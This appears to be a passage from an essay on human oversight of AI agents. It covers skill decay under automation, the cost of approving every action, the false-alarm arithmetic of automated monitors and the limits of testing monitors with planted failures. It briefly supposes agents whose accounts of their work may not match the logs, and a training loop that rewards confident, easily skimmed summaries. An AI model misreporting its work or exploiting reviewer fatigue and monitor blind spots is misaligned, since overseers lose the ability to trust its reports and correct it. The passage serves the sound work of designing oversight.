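Research on pilots suggests that the kind of practice also matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, an engineer who writes code by hand once a month may preserve her typing and syntax better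 than her ability to work out why a system is failing.

A software company loses relatively little when its engineers sometimes work without AI. If an agent doubles an engineer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces her total output by 5%. In medicine, unaided work may harm patients. Given the 8-point gain from AI in trials, doctors who examined 100 of every 1,000 patients without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer people. Hospitals might avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, although the doctors would not practise moving the camera.

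### Should people approve each action at all?

All of these remedies assume that a person should keep checking the system's work. Some people expect this checking to fail and think effort should go into automated monitoring and the power to intervene instead. Anthropic, for example, argues against requiring human approval of every action.

The arithmetic supports this view. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take 104 people working full time. Human approval may also offer little protection, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents produce material faster than people can review it, and also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it.

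However, automated monitoring still leaves people with alerts to check. Suppose one of the 10,000 daily actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day. One reviewer can handle these in a little over eight hours, whereas checking without the monitor would take 104 people. But fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be real, so the reviewer faces the same problem as the airport screener and may start dismissing alerts out of habit.

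Being able to intervene also helps only if someone notices when to do it. The operator of Uber's test car could have braked at any moment, but she was looking at her phone. Bainbridge warned that people who rarely do the task themselves may not be ready to take over.

Even with good monitoring, people would still have to judge:

- whether an alert describes real harm, without relying on the agent's own explanation
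- whether the agent's account of its work matches the logs
- which actions are so costly or hard to reverse that a person should approve them in advance
- what to repair after a failure, and when the system is safe to restart

Mitchell and colleagues argue against relying on better-behaved agents to make these judgements unnecessary, because developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is hypothetical, but it is a reason to check the quality of approvals before training on them.

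Someone must also find out which failures the monitor misses. Suppose a reviewer checks 24 random unflagged actions a day and recognizes half of the failures among them. If she finds none in 6,000 checks over a year, there could still be up to ten failures a day among the 10,000 actions. Engineers can also test the monitor on planted failures. Fatigue doesn't affect it, so they can run thousands of tests a day, but only for the kinds of failure that someone has thought to plant.
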